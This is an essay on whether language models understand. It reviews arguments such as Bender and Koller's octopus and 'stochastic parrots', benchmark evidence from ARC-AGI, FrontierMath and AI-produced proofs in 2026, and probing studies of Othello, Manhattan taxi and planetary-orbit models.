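While Searle and Block imagined systems that behave perfectly, Bender and Koller (2020) predicted in *Climbing towards NLU* that some real systems would fail. They distinguished form, such as marks on a page, from meaning, which they defined as the relation between form and what the speaker is trying to communicate. On their account, understanding a sentence means working out that intention. They argued that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning.

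In their story, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies to A. One day it cuts the cable and takes B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can't build one, but it gets away with replying "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't help.

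Bender and Koller also tried an actual language model, GPT-2. When they gave it the bear emergency, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" It also failed to complete "Three plus five equals" correctly in five attempts, and they argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model. That prediction failed the same year, when OpenAI reported that GPT-3, trained only to predict text, could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly.

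They had anticipated the reply that more text might be enough, and argued that because people constantly have new things to say, the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many responses. But the octopus could respond to something new without having memorised an answer or knowing what the words refer to. If it had read thousands of survival manuals, it could learn that people sharpen sticks and that bears sometimes retreat from loud noise, and combine these facts into useful advice without ever having seen a stick.

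Their argument about meaning may still be right even though this forecast was wrong, but it covers only systems trained only to predict text. They accepted that a system could learn meaning from data that connects words to something else. One of their examples was a model that had read a great deal of computer code but never seen what any of it does. The argument therefore leaves open whether the leading models of 2026, which also learn from running code and from images, can learn meaning.

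Some philosophers think that even a model trained only on text can refer to things. As Chen and colleagues describe the reasoning, people today can talk about Napoleon without having met him because a chain of earlier speakers and writers leads back to him, and a model trained on their texts is connected to the same chain. This would make the model different from the ant in philosopher Hilary Putnam's example, which Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) retells. The ant crawls through sand and happens to trace a likeness of Winston Churchill, but it hasn't made a picture of him, because Churchill had nothing to do with the path it took. Critics reply that reference also requires perception of the world or an intention to communicate.

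Settling this question wouldn't change a forecast of AGI. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex. If it had learned about a different patient, also called Alex, it would have ended up in exactly the same internal state. It would therefore behave the same way in both cases, even if one might say that it understands only the Alex it has met.

The phrase "stochastic parrot" combines this question about reference with a claim about ability. Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell introduced it in a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. "Stochastic" means random, and they described a model as stitching together pieces of language according to probability, "without any reference to meaning". Sam Altman responded the next year that he was a stochastic parrot too, "and so r u". The new mathematical results of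 2026 count heavily against the phrase if it means that models can only recombine phrases they have read. It could instead mean that models' words don't refer to anything. A correct proof doesn't refute that claim, but the claim doesn't imply that there is any proof models can't find.

### Judging capabilities

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind define AGI by how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it can handle. They leave out humanlike thought and understanding because these concern how a system gets its results. They leave out consciousness for the same reason, and also because scientists have no agreed way to measure it. According to Bakshi, they rated the leading models of the time as "Emerging" AGI and found no deployed system at the next level, "Competent".

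This makes the definition much easier to use in a forecast. But capabilities can't be observed directly either. Testers see a limited number of performances and must judge how far the ability behind them extends. Evidence about a system's inner workings can help with that judgement, even for someone who doesn't make understanding a condition for AGI.

A February 2026 commentary in *Nature* argued that current language models already have human-level general intelligence. It required "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities" and judged models by the standard people apply to each other, which doesn't demand perfection. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) objected that this argument assumes functionalism, which Salvaggio describes as the view that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. He would say only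 that a model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law.

Salvaggio's description fits behaviourism better than functionalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* defines functionalism as the view that a mental state is what it is because of its causal role, whatever it is made of. A functionalist can agree that Block's machine isn't intelligent, because nothing inside it does the job that beliefs and plans do in a person. The *Nature* commentary could also treat behaviour as good evidence of intelligence without claiming that intelligence is nothing more than behaviour.

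Salvaggio's other, stronger objection is that developers train models to produce text that seems thoughtful, so treating such text as proof of thought is circular. This is a good reason to distrust an impressive conversation. It matters much less when the success of the work doesn't depend on the reader's impression, and Salvaggio accepts that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. He also attributes a language model's apparent powers to language itself and to the reader's interpretation. That is hard to apply to mathematics, because a generous interpretation can't make an invalid proof valid.

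Salvaggio could agree with the *Nature* paper about everything a model can do. The dispute is mainly over what to call the model, though the name may affect how far people trust it with work that nobody can easily check. Salvaggio worries, for example, about lonely people who feel consoled by a chatbot while becoming more isolated.

Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute suggested in 2023 that there may be several kinds of understanding. Language models might have a kind that works best for problems with vast recorded knowledge, while human understanding works better for problems with little data but clear causes. Chen and colleagues also allow for several kinds, and recommend specifying both the system and what it is supposed to understand. They imagine four scientists arguing about whether an AI understands anxiety. The first looks at patterns inside the system, the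 second at its test scores, the third at its training history and the fourth at whether it has ever felt anxious. The scientists would have to agree on what they are asking before more data could settle the argument.

If Mitchell and Krakauer are right, progress should be uneven, with AI far ahead of people in some fields and behind them in others. The contrast between week-long software projects and the café in Stockholm fits this, although it could also reflect how much training the models had in each task. The computer scientist Stratos Idreos told the Harvard Gazette that specialised models might find cures for rare diseases without knowing what a disease is. A system with that kind of strength in enough fields could meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, but it would not be TED-AI if people remained better at even one large class of cognitive tasks.

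## Can test results show that a system understands?

A test can only sample the abilities that make up functional understanding. How strongly a pass indicates understanding depends on what share of candidates would pass without it. Suppose 95% of students who understand a subject pass an exam, and so do 10% of those who don't. A student who understands the subject is then 9.5 times as likely to pass as one who doesn't. Now suppose 95% of AI models that understand the subject pass the same exam, but so do 80% of those that don't, perhaps because they were trained on thousands of similar exams. A model that understands the subject is then only about 1.2 times as likely to pass as one that doesn't, so a pass is much weaker evidence of understanding.

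### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. For example, someone who believes a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

Suppose people hold only three ideas of what a haiku is: the right one, the 5-8-5 version, and "any poem of three lines". An examiner shows them a 5-8-5 poem about traffic and asks whether it is a haiku. Only someone with the right idea answers no, so this one question is enough to show who has it. But a model might have learned an idea that no person holds, such as "any three-line poem that mentions a season". It would also answer no, because the poem mentions no season, but it would wrongly accept a 4-4-4 poem about autumn.

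The formal definition generalises this. An interpretation f labels every possible example of a concept as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. A keystone set S is a minimal set of questions for which the following holds for every interpretation f that people actually have:

if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A model has "potemkin understanding" if it gets every question in S right but its interpretation differs from f*. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

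To look for such cases, the researchers used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, including slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, they asked it to judge whether examples were valid, produce an example that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. In one case GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then seemed to recognise that they didn't rhyme.

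The researchers also measured incoherence by asking a model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asking it in a separate query whether its answer was an example.

| Model | Wrong when classifying | Wrong when generating | Wrong when editing | Contradicted its own example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 5% |
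| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 7% |
| Average | 28% | 40% | 40% | 11% |

The table gives plain error rates. Mancoridis and colleagues report 0.55 for classification and 0.22 for incoherence because they double the error rate on yes-or-no questions, so that guessing scores 1. Doubling is defensible, but a reader could easily take 0.55 to mean that the models got most of the examples wrong, when they got 72% right. It also makes classification look harder than generating or editing, where the researchers didn't double the error rate, even though the models made fewer mistakes on classification.

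A bigger weakness is the assumption that a person who can define a concept can use it. Students often memorise the definition of Pareto optimality and then can't find a Pareto-optimal outcome in a table. The researchers didn't give their tasks to people, so nobody knows how much lower human error rates would be. Instead, they judged from examples of the failures that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make them. Some of the labels are also debatable. For the psychological biases, the researchers took 40 texts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and hired behavioural scientists online to label them. Two experts could easily disagree about whether an angry post shows a particular bias.

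The researchers also made the keystones harder by requiring a model to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept. This improved the models' later performance only modestly. But the standard was strict, since a model had to get ten more questions right, and one that was right 90% of the time would do so only 35% of the time.

The self-contradictions are harder to dismiss, because they don't depend on a comparison with people or on anyone else's labels. If GPT-4o gives something as an example of a slant rhyme and then labels it as not one, at least one of its answers is wrong. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted themselves almost a third of the time. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did so 2% of the time or less.

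Reasoning didn't help in another automatic test. After answering an MMLU question correctly, a model wrote five related questions and gave each a correct answer and a deliberately, slightly wrong one. It then graded the answers in separate queries. The grade contradicted what the model had intended 31% of the time on average, and 33% of the time for o3-mini, a reasoning model. Claude, for example, correctly worked out that two people were third cousins and then rejected the answer. The researchers treat such rates as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because the test misses mistakes that the model fails to notice when grading. But some contradictions may be slips rather than misunderstandings, as when a teacher who understands addition marks one sum wrongly.

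These results are good evidence that a 2025 model's correct definition of a concept was a poor predictor of whether it could use the concept. They don't rule out an exam that tests understanding, since an examiner who knows what mistakes models make can write questions that expose those mistakes. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the tests on the leading models of 2026, so the error rates in the table shouldn't be applied to them.

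### When the model has seen the questions

Contamination means that a test's questions, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. If 30% of the questions leaked and a model gets 95% of those right but only 50% of the others, it scores 63.5%, which overstates its ability on new questions by more than a quarter. Developers can search the training data for exact copies and remove them, but translated questions and forum discussions of the answers are much harder to find.

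Testers can change the surface details of a question while keeping the reasoning the same. In 2024 Apple researchers did this with a popular set of school maths problems. Most models' scores fell when the names and numbers changed, and some fell much further when a problem also contained an irrelevant remark. Such a fall suggests that a model relied partly on memory, though bigger numbers also make the arithmetic harder. To separate the two effects, a tester would need to give both versions to people too.

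A more radical version changes the laws of physics. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) includes a world in which force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration, so a cart stops as soon as nobody is pushing it. Three models each had five attempts at writing rules for this world and predicting what would happen in it, and only six of the 15 attempts passed.

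The reasons for failure are more informative than the pass rate. GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five attempts, but failed three of them because its set of rules was bloated, repetitive or lacked the cross-references it had been told to include. None of the 45 numerical predictions combined the right direction of change with a size taken from ordinary physics, an error one might expect from a model that was half remembering a textbook. The study is small, with only five attempts per model, but GPT-5.5's failures look more like bad drafting than a failure to understand.

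Another defence is to keep the questions secret. Epoch AI does this with most of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. When its hardest tier, Tier 4, came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Memorised answers can't plausibly explain a rise that large. But a model, like a mathematician, can sometimes guess a final answer from a pattern without being able to prove it, so a test that marks only the answer doesn't show whether the model could prove it.

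### Three rounds of ARC-AGI

Chollet designed the ARC benchmarks with new tasks so that solvers could not rely on memorised answers. In the first version, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "fill every closed shape with yellow", and apply it to a new grid. The tasks require almost no prior knowledge, so the score should reflect how well a solver learns from a few examples.

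| Version | What the solver has to do | What it was meant to isolate | People | Leading AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Find the rule behind a few pairs of grids | Learning a new rule from few examples | Some people can solve nearly every task | 87.5% in December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | The same, with several rules at work in one task | Combining rules and applying them in context | At least two people solved every task | Close to the maximum by March 2026 |
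| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Play simple games without instructions | Exploring, modelling, choosing goals and planning | People can solve every game | 62.7% or 99.9% in September 2026, depending on the harness |

Language models got much bigger between 2019 and 2024 but made little progress on ARC-AGI-1. Then OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, scored 87.5% using a great deal of computing power. The Decoder wrote that ARC-AGI-1 was probably the first benchmark to identify this breakthrough precisely. Chollet took the result seriously because o3, unlike earlier models, could adapt to tasks it hadn't seen. He didn't call o3 AGI, since it still failed some very easy tasks. He proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can think of tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

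ARC-AGI-2 didn't last as long. The blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* describes it as "almost saturated" by the time its successor came out in March 2026. The organisers had further doubts about what these scores meant after noticing in late 2025 that Gemini 3's reasoning used the benchmark's usual number code for colours, although the prompt hadn't mentioned colours. The model had evidently seen many ARC tasks in training. It couldn't have memorised the secret tasks that way, but the format was no longer new to it.

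ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with 135 small games. Players get no instructions on what the controls do or how to win. In the spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays and finds that the models often identified what a single move did but misinterpreted the game as a whole. Sometimes a model dropped a correct hypothesis or kept a wrong one.

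Astra made far fewer such mistakes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard harness, slightly below the 66% that Forlini reported. With a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, the score was 99.9%. Astra also learned quickly. ARC Prize had counted how many actions about 500 members of the public needed. With the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure even after AI could finish the games.

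In the standard harness, Astra kept notes in its own compact notation, listing where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. These notes are good evidence of functional understanding because they described rules that nobody had given Astra, and Astra used them to win.

"People can solve every game" doesn't mean that a typical person solves them all, and the human median for each level counts only those who finished it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the human baseline was originally the second-best person, and that the organisers later moved it towards typical play, which makes high scores easier to get. That change can't account for a rise from under 1% to 62.7%, but it makes the two figures less comparable. Astra's run with the standard harness cost $26,098, which is at least $190 a game even if it played all 135, while ARC Prize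 paid people about $13 for each game they attempted.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet argued that a true AGI would eventually solve it without special help, because ordinary people can. By that standard, the 62.7% matters more than the 99.9%, and the benchmark isn't yet solved. ARC Prize calls Astra's results a major milestone but not AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. It had also said at the launch that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it hasn't changed its standard in response to the results.

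This position means that no ARC score could establish AGI. Chollet's criterion of running out of tasks is more useful because we can observe progress toward it. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 about one, and ARC-AGI-3 six months before a model passed 60%. The organisers are finding it harder to think of short, self-contained tasks that people can do and AI can't. People can run a café for two months and AI still can't, but that task is neither short nor self-contained.

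### Mathematics without an answer key

A model can't have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody has solved, but until recently such problems were too hard for models to be an informative test. In July 2025 several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but those problems have known answers (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026). In June 2026 the best model got six or seven out of ten on First Proof, a set of research-level questions (Howlett, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, 2026).

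A problem listed as open may already have been solved. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős, and 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025. Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that some of these had been solved years earlier and that someone had only just rediscovered the solution. A model that "solves" an obscure problem may likewise have found the answer in an old paper. That explanation is much less plausible for a problem that specialists have worked on for decades.

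On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, written by an unreleased model. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. Grossman (2026) reports in *Mathslopapocalypse* that OpenAI withdrew three papers and revised 14 within a day.

The model had tried about 4,000 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted. This is a low success rate, but people had tried and failed to solve every one of these problems.

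About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof spells out every step, and a small program checks that each one follows from the definitions and earlier steps. People only have to check that the first few lines state the theorem they had in mind, without having to trust the model or follow the argument.

One of the October theorems concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a strip between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis places all of them on the centre line, at 1/2. The model proved that none lie beyond 7/8 and therefore, by symmetry, that none lie below 1/8. This means the usual estimate for the number of primes below x is wrong by at most about x^(7/8). For x = 10^16, that is roughly 10^14 out of about 2.8 × 10^14 primes. The full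 hypothesis would lower this bound to roughly 10^8. Before October, nobody had excluded zeros from more than a narrowing region at the edges of the strip.

OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture on 18 October and formalized it in Lean the next day, and the company published both versions on 26 October. The conjecture dates from 1991 and concerns how sharply waves can focus. It implies the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions. The Kakeya conjecture concerns how little room one needs to turn a needle in every direction, and Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl settled its three-dimensional case in 2025. Wang received a Fields Medal in 2026 largely for that proof.

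On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in the language (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The next day, independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers and confirmed it.

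In a comment quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign for decades, so nobody chose it afterwards because it turned out to be easy. This is a reply to anyone who suspects, because OpenAI's model failed on most of the 4,000 problems, that the October successes were problems that happened to suit a machine. Yudkowsky adds that a week before the announcement, forecasters expected a proof in 2035. The hypothesis is also one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts had thought AI might or might not solve one by 2040. It has now done so, with one mathematician's help.

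### Do models only recombine?

A fast machine might succeed in mathematics without much insight by searching for counterexamples. To disprove a statement about all networks of a certain kind, a computer can try millions of networks and needs to find only one that breaks the rule, whereas a proof has to cover infinitely many cases. One of the results Wiblin discussed in July, an OpenAI model's disproof of a central conjecture in discrete geometry, seemed to fit this explanation.

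Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 problems in the autumn's results, or 21%. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) analyzed the 300 most-discussed open problems and found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. So proofs make up, if anything, a slightly larger share of AI's successes than of people's.

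Blind recombination can't explain the proofs either. If a proof has 100 steps with ten plausible moves at each, there are 10^100 ways to proceed. Lean can reject a bad proof once it is written, but it can't guide the choice of moves. A model that finds a valid proof after a few hours of computing must be very good at choosing them.

The critics have a better case when they say that AI recombines known methods. The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from another field, ergodic theory. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he describes finding it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The zeta function paper likewise describes its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

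But Sauer called those solutions "deeply creative", and he began by repeating the common wisdom that mathematicians apply the same few tricks again and again. If combining known methods in unexpected places shows a lack of understanding, then most mathematicians also lack understanding. Some of the models' choices also went against the usual approach. For decades, people trying to prove that no algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions had looked for a certain kind of formula that picks out the whole numbers. The model's 62-page proof doesn't need one.

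The race to find complicated elliptic curves fits the critics' view better. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and mathematicians look for points on it whose coordinates are whole numbers or fractions, such as x = 3, y = 5. A line through two such points usually meets the curve at a third, so a few points can generate infinitely many others. The rank is the number of independent points needed to generate all such points, apart from a finite set. Mathematicians had searched for high-rank curves for years before Claude beat the record in days, Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*. In October, Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li took the record back with a curve of rank at least 32, which theHigherGeometer (2026) posted on Mastodon.

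However, all these record searches used a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006, as Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026). AI sped up a known search, but it supplied no new way to construct such curves and didn't settle whether ranks can grow without limit. The contrast with the Riemann hypothesis is a reason not to judge a system's originality from a single problem.

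The results of 2026 therefore refute the claim that models can only restate what they have read, and make it hard to argue that models can't use ideas in new settings. There is much less evidence about whether models can invent the kind of concept that opens a new field. People posed all 372 of the October problems, so the release tested a model's ability to answer questions but not its ability to think of good ones.

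### Proofs that nobody can follow

William Thurston, a Fields Medallist, argued in a 1994 essay that mathematicians' task is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of it. One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by using a computer to check a huge number of cases. Thurston thought the proof was controversial mostly because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true and couldn't learn this from the computer's work. He thought doubts about whether it was true had little to do with the controversy.

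Thurston had also seen what can happen when someone proves results faster than other people can absorb them. Early in his career he proved one theorem after another about foliations, which divide a space into layers. His papers were hard to learn from, and other mathematicians began to leave the subject. He later put more effort into helping people understand his methods, even though it meant proving fewer theorems himself.

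The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme case of what worried him. Alpöge published no explanation in ordinary language and said that a written version would run to 60,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, calls the proof almost unreadable for people. Alpöge also wrote that most of the proof is probably unnecessary, so its length doesn't show that the main idea is complicated.

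Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. In *Slow Maths*, Gallagher (2026), who heads the French Mathematical Society, compares AI to doping and thinks the race for publications had already distracted her profession from the purpose of its work. Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist, is more welcoming of the October release in *The Mathocalypse*. He argues that if people understood the ideas in all 372 solutions, they could do all sorts of new things with them. He therefore wants to keep human understanding central, unless people are content to let AI understand and apply the ideas for them.

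Thurston was writing about people's understanding, and a proof that no person can follow doesn't settle whether the system that produced it understands the subject. A correct proof does show that the system can reach a true conclusion by valid steps. A person with functional understanding could also say which idea the proof mainly depends on, leave out what isn't needed and use the idea elsewhere. There is some evidence that OpenAI's model can use ideas elsewhere. Four other papers in the October release cite the zeta function result, and the proof about equations in fractions relies on two new theorems from the same release.

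Explaining and simplifying are harder to test, because Lean can check whether a proof is valid but not whether it is clear. The Mathathon, a competition at Caltech, may offer a way to test them. Its organisers first planned to have students use AI to work on open problems, and thousands of people signed a protest letter. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a column on AI and mathematics, the two sides then agreed to look for new proofs of old results. One candidate is a 1963 proof that fills more than 250 pages and an entire journal issue. If a model could reduce it to 20 pages that a graduate student could follow, Lean could confirm that the shorter proof was correct, and the student could say whether it explained anything.

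## Can looking inside a model settle the question?

If understanding means having an internal model of a subject and using it, researchers can look for it inside the network instead of inferring it from test scores. The people who run a network can read every weight and vector in it, which is far more than a neuroscientist can get from a brain. But the numbers are unlabeled, so researchers have to work out what they represent and whether the network uses them.

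### The Othello experiment

The best-known attempt used Othello, a board game in which two players place discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can alter many squares.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million Othello games to predict the next move. The training data listed only the squares, such as D6 or C4, in the order they were played, with no board or rules. The moves were legal but random, so there was no strategy to learn. After training, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. When the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and left every game that began with it out of the training data,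 the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the model can't simply have memorised games.

Next they looked for the board inside the model by training a probe, a small separate network that takes one of the model's internal vectors and predicts whether a given square is empty, black or white. Always predicting "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time on vectors from the model's seventh layer. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on vectors from an untrained model, which still carry some traces of the moves.

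This readout shows that the model's vectors contain information about the board, but not that the model uses it. A mechanic can estimate a car's speed from the noise of its tyres, but muffling the noise won't slow the car down. To test whether the model uses the information, Li and colleagues altered the vectors. In one case, they adjusted them until the probe's output for E6 changed from a white disc to a black one, while its output for every other square stayed the same. They had to repeat the adjustment in the later layers, which otherwise partly restored the original disc. Then they let the model finish computing and compared its predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

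Across 1,000 such cases, the model made an average of 0.12 mistakes per position. If its predictions had stayed as they were before the change, the average would have been 2.68. In another 1,000 cases, the altered board was one that no legal game can produce, and the model averaged 0.06 mistakes, compared with 2.59 if its predictions had not changed. These cases are the most convincing part of the experiment because no training game contained such boards, so the model can't have learned what to play on them by example. It must have worked out the moves from the board represented in its vectors.

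Li and colleagues needed a fairly complicated probe, because a simple weighted sum of the numbers in a vector was wrong at least 20% of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a weighted sum works if the probe classifies discs as "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white". The model predicts both players' moves, so the relevant fact about a disc is whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board layout from all of them, with up to 99% accuracy.

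### A taxi driver without a map?

Othello might be a favourable case. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers on taxi rides, each written as an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "N, NW, E". One model learned from shortest routes and another from random wandering. Both almost always chose a legal next turn, and the one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

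The researchers then tested whether each model's answers were consistent. If two taxis reach the same corner by different routes and are heading for the same place, the same onward routes are open to both. The answers of the model trained on shortest routes matched this rule only 10% of the time, and those of the model trained on wandering routes 50% of the time. When the researchers drew the map implied by the second model's routes, it contained streets that pointed in impossible directions and passed over other streets. A correct map with random errors added at the same rate looked much closer to the real Manhattan.

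The researchers showed why this matters by adding detours, which forced the taxi to take the legal turn that the model considered least likely. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 66%. That model's training rides averaged about 38 turns, and about 68% of rides of that length would have no detour. The model therefore seems to have failed on almost every ride with even one detour.

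All these tests were based on the models' outputs. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the wandering model and found a pattern for nearly every intersection. They could usually recover which intersection each street led to. They also moved the taxi, much as Li and colleagues had flipped a disc, by subtracting the pattern for its current intersection and adding the pattern for one next to its destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the model's next turn was the one that would reach the destination from the new position.

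This model had a good map and used it, but it had trouble keeping track of its position. The patterns for thousands of intersections overlap because most of the variation among them fits into 244 dimensions. When the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and was still far from its destination, which almost never happened in training, the signal for its current position became much weaker, and the signal for a wrong intersection was sometimes stronger. When the researchers kept strengthening the correct signal, the share of rides with an illegal turn fell from 8.5% to 2.7%. But success on the hardest detour test rose only from 63% to 72%, so losing track of its position may not have been the model's only problem.

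The shortest-route model came out much worse.

| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random wandering |
|---|---|---|
| Training rides | 2.9 million | 91 million |
| Next turn is legal | Nearly always | Nearly always |
| Treats two routes to the same corner alike | 10% | 50% |
| Valid routes with a 10% chance of a forced detour at each turn | 6% | 100% |
| Intersections that can be read from the vectors with at least 90% accuracy | 13% | 99.6% |
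| Streets that can be recovered from the vectors | 24% | 89% |

The incoherent map was therefore real, but it belonged to the model that gave the best directions. The wandering model had far more training rides and was a bigger network, which could explain part of the difference, but probably not most of it. A third model, as big as the wandering one and trained on 31 million slightly varied shortest routes, did about as badly as the first. Beckmann and colleagues also found that a smaller model trained on wandering had an excellent map. A model trained only on efficient routes needs little information about where the other streets go.

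### Kepler or Newton?

The third test case was planetary motion. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses early in the 17th century. Isaac Newton later explained them with a force that also applies to falling apples and tides:

force = G × (mass of the sun) × (mass of the planet) ÷ (distance between them)²

where G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer that had learned to predict orbits would get from Kepler to Newton. They trained it on 10 million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

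The researchers then trained the model a little further to output forces, giving it 1% of the true values for our solar system, but it predicted the rest poorly. They repeated this with 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best fitted the model's answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all nonsensical. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × a mass)), which doesn't involve distance. The same search recovered Newton's law when applied to a learning program that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

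The model didn't need forces to do its original job. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the result in a simplified version of the problem. The first study had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as unrelated tokens, so the model had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and varied how many earlier positions the model received. When it received 100, they could read the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly from its vectors, and the forces less well. With only two, they could read the forces almost perfectly and the ellipse less well.

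The model with the longer context also made better predictions. It had learned Kepler's solution, which works well for predicting where a planet will be next year but would be little use if a second star passed by. Liu and colleagues regard only the force-based version as real scientific understanding, though their evidence comes from reading the vectors, without a test like the flipped disc in Othello.

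Unlike frontier models, none of these models had been trained on physics textbooks. In the parallel-worlds test, GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five attempts, even when the laws were unfamiliar. The orbit study is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't automatically produce the deeper law, but it isn't evidence that GPT-5.5 lacks that law.

### When a system runs on many partial rules

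Vafa and colleagues describe their orbit model as a collection of rules of thumb, each of which works for some of the data. They cite other researchers who found "bags of heuristics" in models trained on Othello and arithmetic. One such rule in Othello might be "if a player has just played A4 and the opponent had discs on B4 and C4, those discs have probably changed colour".

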